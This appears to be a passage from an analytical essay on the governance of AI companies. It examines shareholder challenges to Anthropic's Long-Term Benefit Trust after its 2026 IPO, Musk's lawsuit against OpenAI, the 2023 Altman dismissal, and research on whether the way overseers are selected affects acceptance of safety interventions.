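Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, so a shareholder needed 24,097 shares to hold $2 million worth. By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic has very roughly 17 billion shares, so two percent would be about 340 million shares, worth around $28 billion. Listing the company therefore cut the required holding by a factor of about 14,000.

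The number of shares plaintiffs need changes with the price, because the law values the shares on the day the suit begins. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) reports that the stock closed at $97.17 on its first day. At that price, plaintiffs would have needed 20,583 shares, and at $40 they would need 50,000. If the price collapsed after an unpopular delay, shareholders would be angrier but would need more shares to sue.

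Shareholders can combine their holdings, so at the offer price 241 people with 100 shares each could have brought a case. A pension fund, a wealthy individual or a safety organisation with $2 million to invest could bring one alone. The safety organisation would probably have to buy its shares before the decision it wanted to challenge. Suits over harm to the company are usually brought on the company's behalf, and in those suits Delaware requires plaintiffs to have owned stock when the disputed events happened.

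The $2 million threshold applies only to claims about how directors balance competing interests. A shareholder with a single share can still challenge a director's right to a seat or sue over a director's theft from the company.

### Investors' objections to Anthropic's listing

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they would have little influence. Lichtenberg quotes its statement that holders of the public shares generally cannot affect any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic also warned that the structure could make it hard for shareholders to replace directors and managers.

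SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley, an underwriter, to postpone the offering. On 10 November it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. The titles of both appeals refer to the offering as a whole, so they are weak evidence that pension funds were worried about the Trust in particular.

Anthropic's founders' share is part of a longer dispute over unequal voting rights, which large investors have opposed for years. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three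 years, so investors who dislike these structures on principle have often made money by accepting them.

Investors did not boycott Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reported that the underwriters had used their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total sold to 1.127 billion shares. The price rose 17% on the first day and fell more than 9% on the second, during a wider fall in AI stocks. Free Press Journal mentioned worries about the company's high valuation but none about the Trust.

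No shareholder suit over the Trust had appeared in news reports by early December. Only two weeks had passed, and the trustees had not yet done anything as overseers of a listed company that cost investors money. New shareholders also have to wait to put a proposal to a vote by the usual route, because federal rules have long required them to hold their stock for at least a year. Most such proposals are only advisory, and the founders could vote them down.

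Investors may have more influence through the price they pay in the next share sale than through the courts. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure hurt its valuation in its own offering. An investor who helped bring about that change would have weakened an oversight body without suing or winning a vote.

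### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a co-founder and donor who had given it tens of millions of dollars in its early years. He alleged that OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and then turned itself into a business for private gain. He was not suing to protect the value of any shares.

According to Contrary Research, Elon Musk's first suit, in February 2024, accused OpenAI and Altman of breaking a contract by putting profit ahead of the public good. He dropped it that June and filed a new case in federal court in August, whose claims included breach of a charitable trust. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's reorganisation while the case was pending.

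The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that on 18 May the jury ruled against Musk, who had been seeking $150 billion. A successful appeal could still change the result.

Musk did not need a 2% stake to sue OpenAI, and if he had won, the court might have been able to undo parts of the reorganisation. No shareholder suit over a delayed model could have led to such a broad remedy. But donors normally cannot sue a charity just because they dislike what it has become, since policing charities is the attorney general's job. Musk had to show that his gifts came with binding conditions, and much of the evidence was in old emails and conversations. A shareholder with a complaint about Anthropic's Trust can at least start from a written charter.

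The verdict against Musk is also little evidence on whether the Foundation's directors should choose their own successors, because the case did not concern that question. The case did make some of OpenAI's rules public, apparently including the two-thirds vote needed to dismiss the company's chief executive. These rules help people who study OpenAI judge how hard it would be to repeat the board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman.

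### Do unclear appointment rules help a challenger?

A shareholder who suspects a problem with an appointment can begin by asking for documents. Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. Since 2025, the standard list of these records has included board and committee minutes, directors' independence questionnaires, and the written consents shareholders signed in the past three years to act without a meeting.

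These records could fill some of the gaps at Anthropic. If the Trust elected Chris Liddell by written consent, the signed document would show who chose him, which otherwise has to be inferred by counting seats. The nominating committee's papers might include the advance notice of a new trustee and any objections from executives. The trustees' minutes would be harder to get because they belong to the Trust, not the company.

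A shareholder who wants these records to investigate misconduct must show a credible reason to suspect it. An unclear rule is not enough, because a rule can be badly written without anyone having abused it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the Trust to an executive job would be more useful to cite, but a court might well want evidence that he discussed the job while still voting as a trustee.

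Disclosure claims look weaker. A company is liable for materially false or misleading statements in the documents it uses to sell shares, even if nobody meant to deceive. But Anthropic told buyers that its structure was "novel" and that they would have little say. Shareholders would have a strong claim if the company had concealed an agreement letting its chief executive veto trustees. Even then, they could recover damages under the main federal provision on misleading registration statements only if the stock was worth less than its offer price, and Anthropic's shares were still trading above $83 after the second-day fall.

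Doubts about directors' independence matter most when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the case itself, unless at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially. On a full Anthropic board, that means four of seven directors. If the seat that Jay Kreps left is still empty, three of six would be enough, and two of those six, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are executives. A vacancy could therefore make it easier to sue over a deal that benefited the company's executives.

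A shareholder would gain little by showing that a director owed the seat to someone with an interest in the dispute. Under Delaware's 2025 law, a nomination or vote by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director is biased in a conflicted transaction. If executives had quietly suggested Liddell to the trustees, a shareholder would still need to show a friendship, a business tie or something else that might affect his judgment.

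Vague rules are more useful to a challenger than secret ones. A shareholder trying to unseat a director can base an argument on an undefined duty to consult, and the company cannot be sure of defeating it. If the rule were secret, the shareholder would have to guess what the trustees had done wrong. A clear rule that gives trustees a free choice gives the shareholder almost no grounds for a challenge, even if their choice seems odd.

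The firefighters' fund lost because it waited nine years to sue after Moelis & Company had disclosed its contract. A court would find it harder to blame Anthropic's shareholders for failing to challenge the trust agreement while it was secret. If the comparable time limit is three years, as it seems to have been in Moelis, and it runs from the filing of 26 October 2026, someone who objects to the agreement's terms has until about October 2029 to sue. After that, publication would help protect the Trust from such a challenge by investors.

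## Does unclear selection weaken the legitimacy of a safety intervention?

Employees, customers and investors could undo an order to halt a model without going to court, even if the overseers acted entirely within the law. Employees can resign, customers can switch to a competitor and investors can hold back money. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was running the company again within a week.

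### Validity and legitimacy

An order to halt a model is legally valid if the overseers hold their seats lawfully and follow the rules that bind them. Legal validity doesn't settle whether they have the right to make that decision for everyone else, or whether other people believe they do. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does.

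A decision's legal validity, the overseers' right to decide for the public, and the public's trust in them do not always go together. Suppose a company's trustees lawfully fill every seat with friends of the chief executive. Their decisions are valid, but their right to decide for the public is doubtful, and the public may still trust them if nobody knows about the friendships. Or suppose trustees halt a model that would have caused an epidemic, and a court later finds that one of them was appointed at a meeting without a quorum. Most people would be glad of the halt whether or not it was valid.

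Governments create bodies such as the World Trade Organization by treaty. Buchanan and Keohane reject what they call the Pedigree View, that such a body is legitimate simply because states lawfully agreed to it. A dictatorship with no right to rule its own people cannot pass that right on to such a body. This reasoning also raises a problem for Anthropic, whose board lawfully chose the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company's board has no obvious right to decide which risks the public should run, so it could hardly have given the trustees that right.

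Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's legitimacy by whether it avoids serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and lives up to its own procedures and goals, rather than by its pedigree. Outsiders often cannot check these things, so Buchanan and Keohane propose that they instead presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they would need. By that test, Anthropic's Trust had a problem for as long as its agreement was secret, even if every clause was good. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that have neither strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which fairly describes the oversight of AI companies.

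*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) sorts people's reasons for accepting an organisation into self-interest, moral approval and a habit of taking it for granted. An engineer might accept a halt because a disaster would ruin the value of her shares, because she thinks the halt is right, or because she has never thought to question the board. If she accepts it out of habit, learning how the company chose its overseers could make her less willing to go along. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) similarly separates meeting people's expectations from only appearing to meet them. A company that keeps its selection rule secret can appear to meet those expectations when it doesn't.

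### The argument in premises

The case against unclear selection rules needs four premises:

- A safety intervention imposes large costs on people who did not choose the overseers.
- The intervention lasts only if enough of those people accept it.
- Their acceptance depends partly on how the overseers got their seats.
- Unclear rules prevent people from judging how the overseers got their seats.

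If all four hold, unclear rules make a safety intervention less likely to last.

Altman's dismissal endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and in which employees had hoped to turn some of their stock into cash. But the people affected had not chosen the chief executive either, and releasing a model can hurt them too. As Just Security notes in an argument for stronger democratic control of AI, nobody can withdraw a model once a company has released its weights (the numbers that make it work). The absence of a public vote therefore counts as much against the person who releases a model as against the people who stop a release.

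When overseers order a halt, they immediately hurt employees, investors and large customers, who know one another and can organise against the decision. Executives who approve a risky release spread the danger over a huge number of people, most of whom will never hear about the decision. Overseers therefore need acceptance more than executives do, even though neither has a mandate from the public.

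How much acceptance overseers need depends on the intervention. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs hundreds of people to work for the successor every day, while a board that delays a release mainly needs a few executives and engineers not to release the model. A delay that is reversed after two weeks still allows two weeks of testing, but a dismissal that is reversed after five days leaves the overseers worse off than before.

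Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice requested delays and nobody pushed back. The public did not know about these delays, which suggests that short delays can last without much public acceptance. The premise that an intervention needs public acceptance to last is most convincing for interventions that are long, expensive and visible.

### OpenAI in November 2023

Altman's dismissal is the best available test of whether people care how overseers got their seats. The board had shrunk to six members, so four votes were enough to remove him.

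| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 November 2023 | Four directors dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive |
| 19 November | The board refuses to bring Altman back and appoints Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch; Microsoft offers jobs to Altman and any staff who follow him |
| 20 November | Nearly all employees threaten to leave |
| 21 November | The directors agree to rehire Altman, and most of them give up their seats |
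| March 2024 | A law firm completes its review, and Altman rejoins the board |

In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors mentioned a deliberative review but gave no example of anything he had concealed. They said that most of them were independent and that the independent directors held no equity, but they didn't explain how they had become directors.

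The four directors had more evidence than they published. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He later testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

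### What the objectors attacked

By the evening of 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories objected to how the directors had dismissed Altman and told the board it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also complained about the directors' silence, writing "you have never provided any written evidence", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

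The published passages contain no complaint about how the directors had been selected. The employees' demands even relied on the existing selection rule, under which the board chose its own members. According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wanted every director to resign but also wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, who had left the same board that summer.

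Some attacks on the directors came closer to the question of how they were selected. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that she and her colleagues had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The word "coup" implies that the directors had no right to the power they used, but the accusation would have been just as easy to make if a court had appointed them. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, which is a complaint about their beliefs.

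Questions about how directors were selected came up properly only in litigation. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Helen Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board before Toner joined. With no public record of why the directors chose Toner, a lawyer could suggest a hidden loyalty to a competitor just by listing her connections. Even a short record would have let people judge the insinuation for themselves.

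Investors could oppose Altman's removal with little regard to whether the board was legitimate. Venture capital firms looked into legal action, and Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he would support Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, and its offer of jobs let OpenAI employees threaten to leave at little risk to themselves.

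A signature on the letter was therefore a poor measure of the signer's view of the board's right to act. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed it and later testified for Musk's side. According to a report reposted by SarkariForms, she told the jury she had signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to matter even less.

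A board can lose people who don't dispute its authority. Buchanan and Keohane argue that judgments of legitimacy help people coordinate their support for an institution, but people can also coordinate against one. If an engineer expects nearly all her colleagues to leave, she gains little by staying at an empty company, even if she thinks the directors were right. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures on the Monday, well before the final count. The last few hundred people to sign probably knew that most of their colleagues already had.

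The directors' refusal to explain themselves clearly hurt them, but it doesn't fully explain why they lost. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, even though they knew the evidence in the memo better than almost anyone. An explanation might still have persuaded colleagues who knew less.

### The negotiated board and the review

The new board consisted of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* described Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, as instrumental in choosing the new board, even though the directors' job included resisting investors.

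This selection was less orderly than the previous one, in which directors had joined under written bylaws. The new directors emerged from several days of private bargaining under threat. Yet the revolt ended, and Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. This is the strongest evidence from the episode against the idea that acceptance depends on selection, since employees had rejected the directors chosen in the ordinary way. They apparently accepted the new board because it brought Altman back.

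Campbell was less satisfied. She testified that the new members did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Her objection was also about who had joined, and she did not ask for a different way of choosing them.

The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith.

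The decision was therefore valid, but the directors had skipped most of the steps that might have persuaded people to accept it. Some of the secrecy made sense before the vote, because they feared that Altman would block them if he found out, but it made much less sense afterwards, when he already knew.

The review is also a better reason to care about selection than the revolt is. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back. OpenAI published a summary but kept the evidence private, so most readers deciding how much to trust the summary have little to go on except who commissioned the review and how those people were chosen. Anyone who could inspect the evidence could ignore how the overseers were chosen.

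### What one case can show

The dismissal shows that legal validity is not enough, and that overseers can lose even when no one seriously challenges their right to their seats. It cannot show that a better selection process would have made no difference. The directors' silence, the employees' financial interests and Microsoft's offer all worked against the overseers, and any two of these might have been enough to defeat them.

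Altman's firing was also an imperfect example of a safety intervention. WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The former directors would disagree about what counts as a safety concern. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's information cannot oversee safety properly. But nobody had halted a model, and the directors had no alarming test result to show their staff.

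The selection rule was not secret either, since OpenAI's bylaws had been in California's registry of charities for years. So we can learn very little from the episode about what happens when overseers are chosen under a secret rule, as Anthropic's trustees were until October 2026.

### Research on fair procedures

Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades whether people accept a bad result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought officials had treated them fairly saw those officials as more legitimate, largely regardless of whether they had got what they wanted. They also said they obeyed the law more often, though people may not answer this honestly.

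A hearing can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a decision before the researchers made it, others only after it was final, and others not at all. Students who spoke after the decision rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke, and those who spoke beforehand rated it fairest. A hearing for Altman might therefore have changed how employees saw his dismissal even if it had changed no director's vote. Overseers could also use such hearings to make people more satisfied with a decision without improving it.

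In 2001, Jason Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies of fairness, mostly in workplaces. The table shows the correlations they found, corrected for measurement error, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Employees' attitude | Correlation with a fair procedure | Correlation with a fair outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.57 | 0.51 |

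Based on these figures, a fair procedure might do more to keep engineers at the company than to make them like the halt. Keeping engineers was what OpenAI's directors most needed to do. But the difference is small, and employees who already like their employer may rate everything about it as fairer.

Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples in 1996 and found that procedures mattered most when people received an unfavourable outcome. This is encouraging for overseers, because employees would usually see a halt as an unfavourable outcome.

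More recent experiments are less encouraging. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported a series of experiments in Sweden, using both hypothetical and real decisions. Getting the result they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision. Fair procedures helped, but governments could gain only a little acceptance by improving them. Some of the disagreement with earlier work comes from how researchers measure fairness. People who lost are more likely to call the procedure unfair when asked after the decision. Randomly assigning the procedure avoids this problem.

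The closest experiment to AI oversight is about content moderation. Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a set of moderation decisions and randomly varied whether these were attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more to its perceived legitimacy than who had made it. The same should hold for decisions by Meta's Oversight Board or by a committee that halts a model.

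Participants in that experiment had almost nothing at stake. An engineer with shares in the company would have a much stronger preference about the outcome, so procedure would probably influence her less. Participants also did not learn whether a chief executive had picked the experts in the study.

Research on procedure and legitimacy usually examines whether officials listened, gave reasons and behaved politely, and seldom examines how they got their jobs. In a Norwegian survey experiment, Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters varied who sat in a group that made a political decision. People were more willing to accept decisions from experts and from people like themselves. This suggests that the choice of overseers can affect acceptance, but it is weak evidence that people care about the rule for choosing them.

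### The same order from the same five people

Suppose five people order an AI company to hold back a model for three months. Tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the five cannot publish the details without giving amateurs similar help. A planned share sale falls through. We can compare versions of this case in which the five people, their order and their public statement stay the same, but the way they were appointed differs.

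If the overseers were appointed under an unpublished rule, an angry employee will soon ask who appointed them. The company can refuse to answer, which looks bad, or publish the rule in the middle of the dispute. Publishing it would help, but people would wonder why the company had waited and whether it had changed the text beforehand.

If the company had published the rule years earlier, the answer would fit in one sentence. The employee might still dislike it, especially if the five had chosen one another. But she would have known about the rule when she took the job, so she would find it harder to say someone had deceived her.

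If a public authority had appointed the overseers, critics could blame an elected government and try to vote it out. The authority could probably also fine the company for disobeying, and might apply the same restriction to competitors, so that employees could not escape the halt by moving to Microsoft. Much of the advantage of a public appointment comes from these powers, so a government that appointed five people to a private committee without legal backing would lose most of it.

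In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic models that it considered dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government now had both the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Fortune (2026), "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this." He was objecting to how officials had reached the decision, not to how they had been appointed, which was publicly known. OpenAI's employees had made a similar complaint in 2023.

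Publishing the appointment rule would therefore probably have a modest effect, and a good explanation might have a larger one. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing technology workers the same halt order, randomly assigning each worker one of the three appointment methods and either a detailed or a vague explanation. They could then ask whether the workers would sign a letter demanding that the overseers resign. The answers could show whether the appointment method matters more when the explanation is poor.

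Even a modest effect could matter if employees are watching one another. Suppose a halt fails once 60% of the staff sign such a letter. A published rule that reduces support for the letter from 62% to 57% would save the halt, but one that reduces it from 97% to 92% would not. At OpenAI, 97% had signed by the Monday evening, but support might have been much closer to the threshold on the Friday.

### Can people judge overseers without the rule?

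People judge how overseers got their seats even when the rules are unclear, using the overseers' careers, their friends and whoever announced their appointment. Few of OpenAI's employees are likely to have read its bylaws before forming a view. A published rule helps mostly because a few lawyers, journalists and critics read it and tell everyone else whether anything is wrong.

Secrecy makes these judgments less accurate, in either direction. Outsiders would have trusted the trustees too much if Anthropic's unpublished agreement had contained a veto for the chief executive, and critics would have trusted them too little if it had contained strong protections. A company with an embarrassing rule may gain more acceptance by hiding it, which would be a reason not to rely on acceptance as the only measure of legitimacy. The company would also face an uglier dispute if the rule leaked during a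 halt.

Vague appointment rules can put the validity of the overseers' order in doubt. If two groups of trustees each claim a majority and give an engineer contradictory instructions, she can't determine which order is valid by deciding which group she respects more. It is easiest for her to follow her manager until a court rules. A vague rule is therefore more dangerous to a safety intervention than a secret rule or a clear rule that leaves overseers wide discretion, even if most employees have never thought about legitimacy.

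### Central banks and courts

Central banks often make decisions that hurt people who did not choose their officials. Under Paul Volcker, the US Federal Reserve fought inflation by letting interest rates rise to nearly 20%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Builders mailed lumber to the Fed in protest, and farmers drove tractors to its headquarters. The policy survived the protests. Inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, and President Reagan reappointed Volcker.

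Volcker's selection was easy to explain, since a president had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him. This gave elected politicians some responsibility for his decisions and a reason not to disown him immediately. But the Fed also had advantages that no AI company's trustees have. Americans had no competing dollar to switch to, and Volcker could point to a falling inflation rate. If overseers order a halt that prevents a disaster, the only visible result may be lost revenue.

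Some of the people who set US interest rates have a less clear mandate. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks take turns voting on rates. Each bank's directors choose its president, subject to the approval of the Fed's governors in Washington, and commercial banks elect half of the directors who make that choice. The rule is public, and borrowers pay the resulting interest rates even though few of them know it. Suchman attributes this kind of acceptance to habit, and Anthropic's Trust is too new to rely on it.

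India's Supreme Court is a better comparison for Anthropic's Trust, because its senior judges largely choose new judges. For years these senior judges, known as the collegium, published almost nothing about their reasons for choosing someone. In 2014 Parliament voted to replace the collegium with a commission that included the law minister. The court struck down the change in 2015 by four votes to one, and the dissenting judge criticised the collegium's secrecy. The collegium began publishing its recommendations in 2017.

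Governments obeyed the court's judgments throughout, so a body that chooses its own members in secret can make decisions that last. But the secrecy gave politicians a respectable argument for taking over appointments. An AI company's founders could use the same argument against trustees who had just delayed a model, and the trustees, unlike the judges, could not strike down the change.

The US Supreme Court shows the limits of a clear appointment rule. The president nominates justices and the Senate confirms them. In 2016 Republican senators refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee because an election was approaching, and in 2020 they confirmed Donald Trump's nominee eight days before an election. Both decisions were legally valid, but many Americans found the combination outrageous. In June 2022 Gallup found that only a quarter of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence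 in the court. New York's leaders denounced its ruling on guns that month but still rewrote the state's law within eight days.

New York complied because the alternative was to defy the whole legal system. An AI company's overseers have much weaker backing, since they would first have to persuade a court to enforce their order. At the same level of public distrust, a company would be much more likely to defy its overseers than a state would be to defy the justices.

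### Good reasons and easy targets

The best objection to worrying about selection is that good reasons for an intervention matter more than how its overseers were chosen. If overseers can show that a model helped testers make a pathogen, few reasonable people will ask who appointed them. Without evidence, even an impeccable appointment may not persuade people to accept the intervention. The experiments on outcomes and the complaints of OpenAI's employees both support this, so an overseer with a week to spare before a halt should probably spend it preparing the explanation.

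However, the objection depends on overseers being able to share their reasons. The most alarming evidence may be too dangerous to publish, or experts may disagree about what it means. People then need what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, meaning a reason to follow an order without first deciding that it is correct. An employee might have one if she knows that the overseers understand the technology and that nobody with a stake in the release chose them. Outside experts could examine the secret evidence and vouch for the decision, but people would then want to know who chose those experts.

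Clear rules might also show opponents whom to capture. American advocacy groups spend millions of dollars on Supreme Court confirmations because they know which senators will decide. If an AI company announced that the head of a scientific academy would appoint its next overseer, investors and governments would know to lobby that person and to try to influence who becomes head of the academy.

This is a reason to divide the appointments among more than one person and spread them over several years. It is a weaker reason to keep the selection rule unclear. In November 2023 Altman's supporters could bargain over OpenAI's new board directly by threatening a mass staff departure, so they did not need to find a weak point in its selection rule. A rule that let an outside body fill some seats would at least have forced them to persuade someone who did not work for OpenAI or invest in it.
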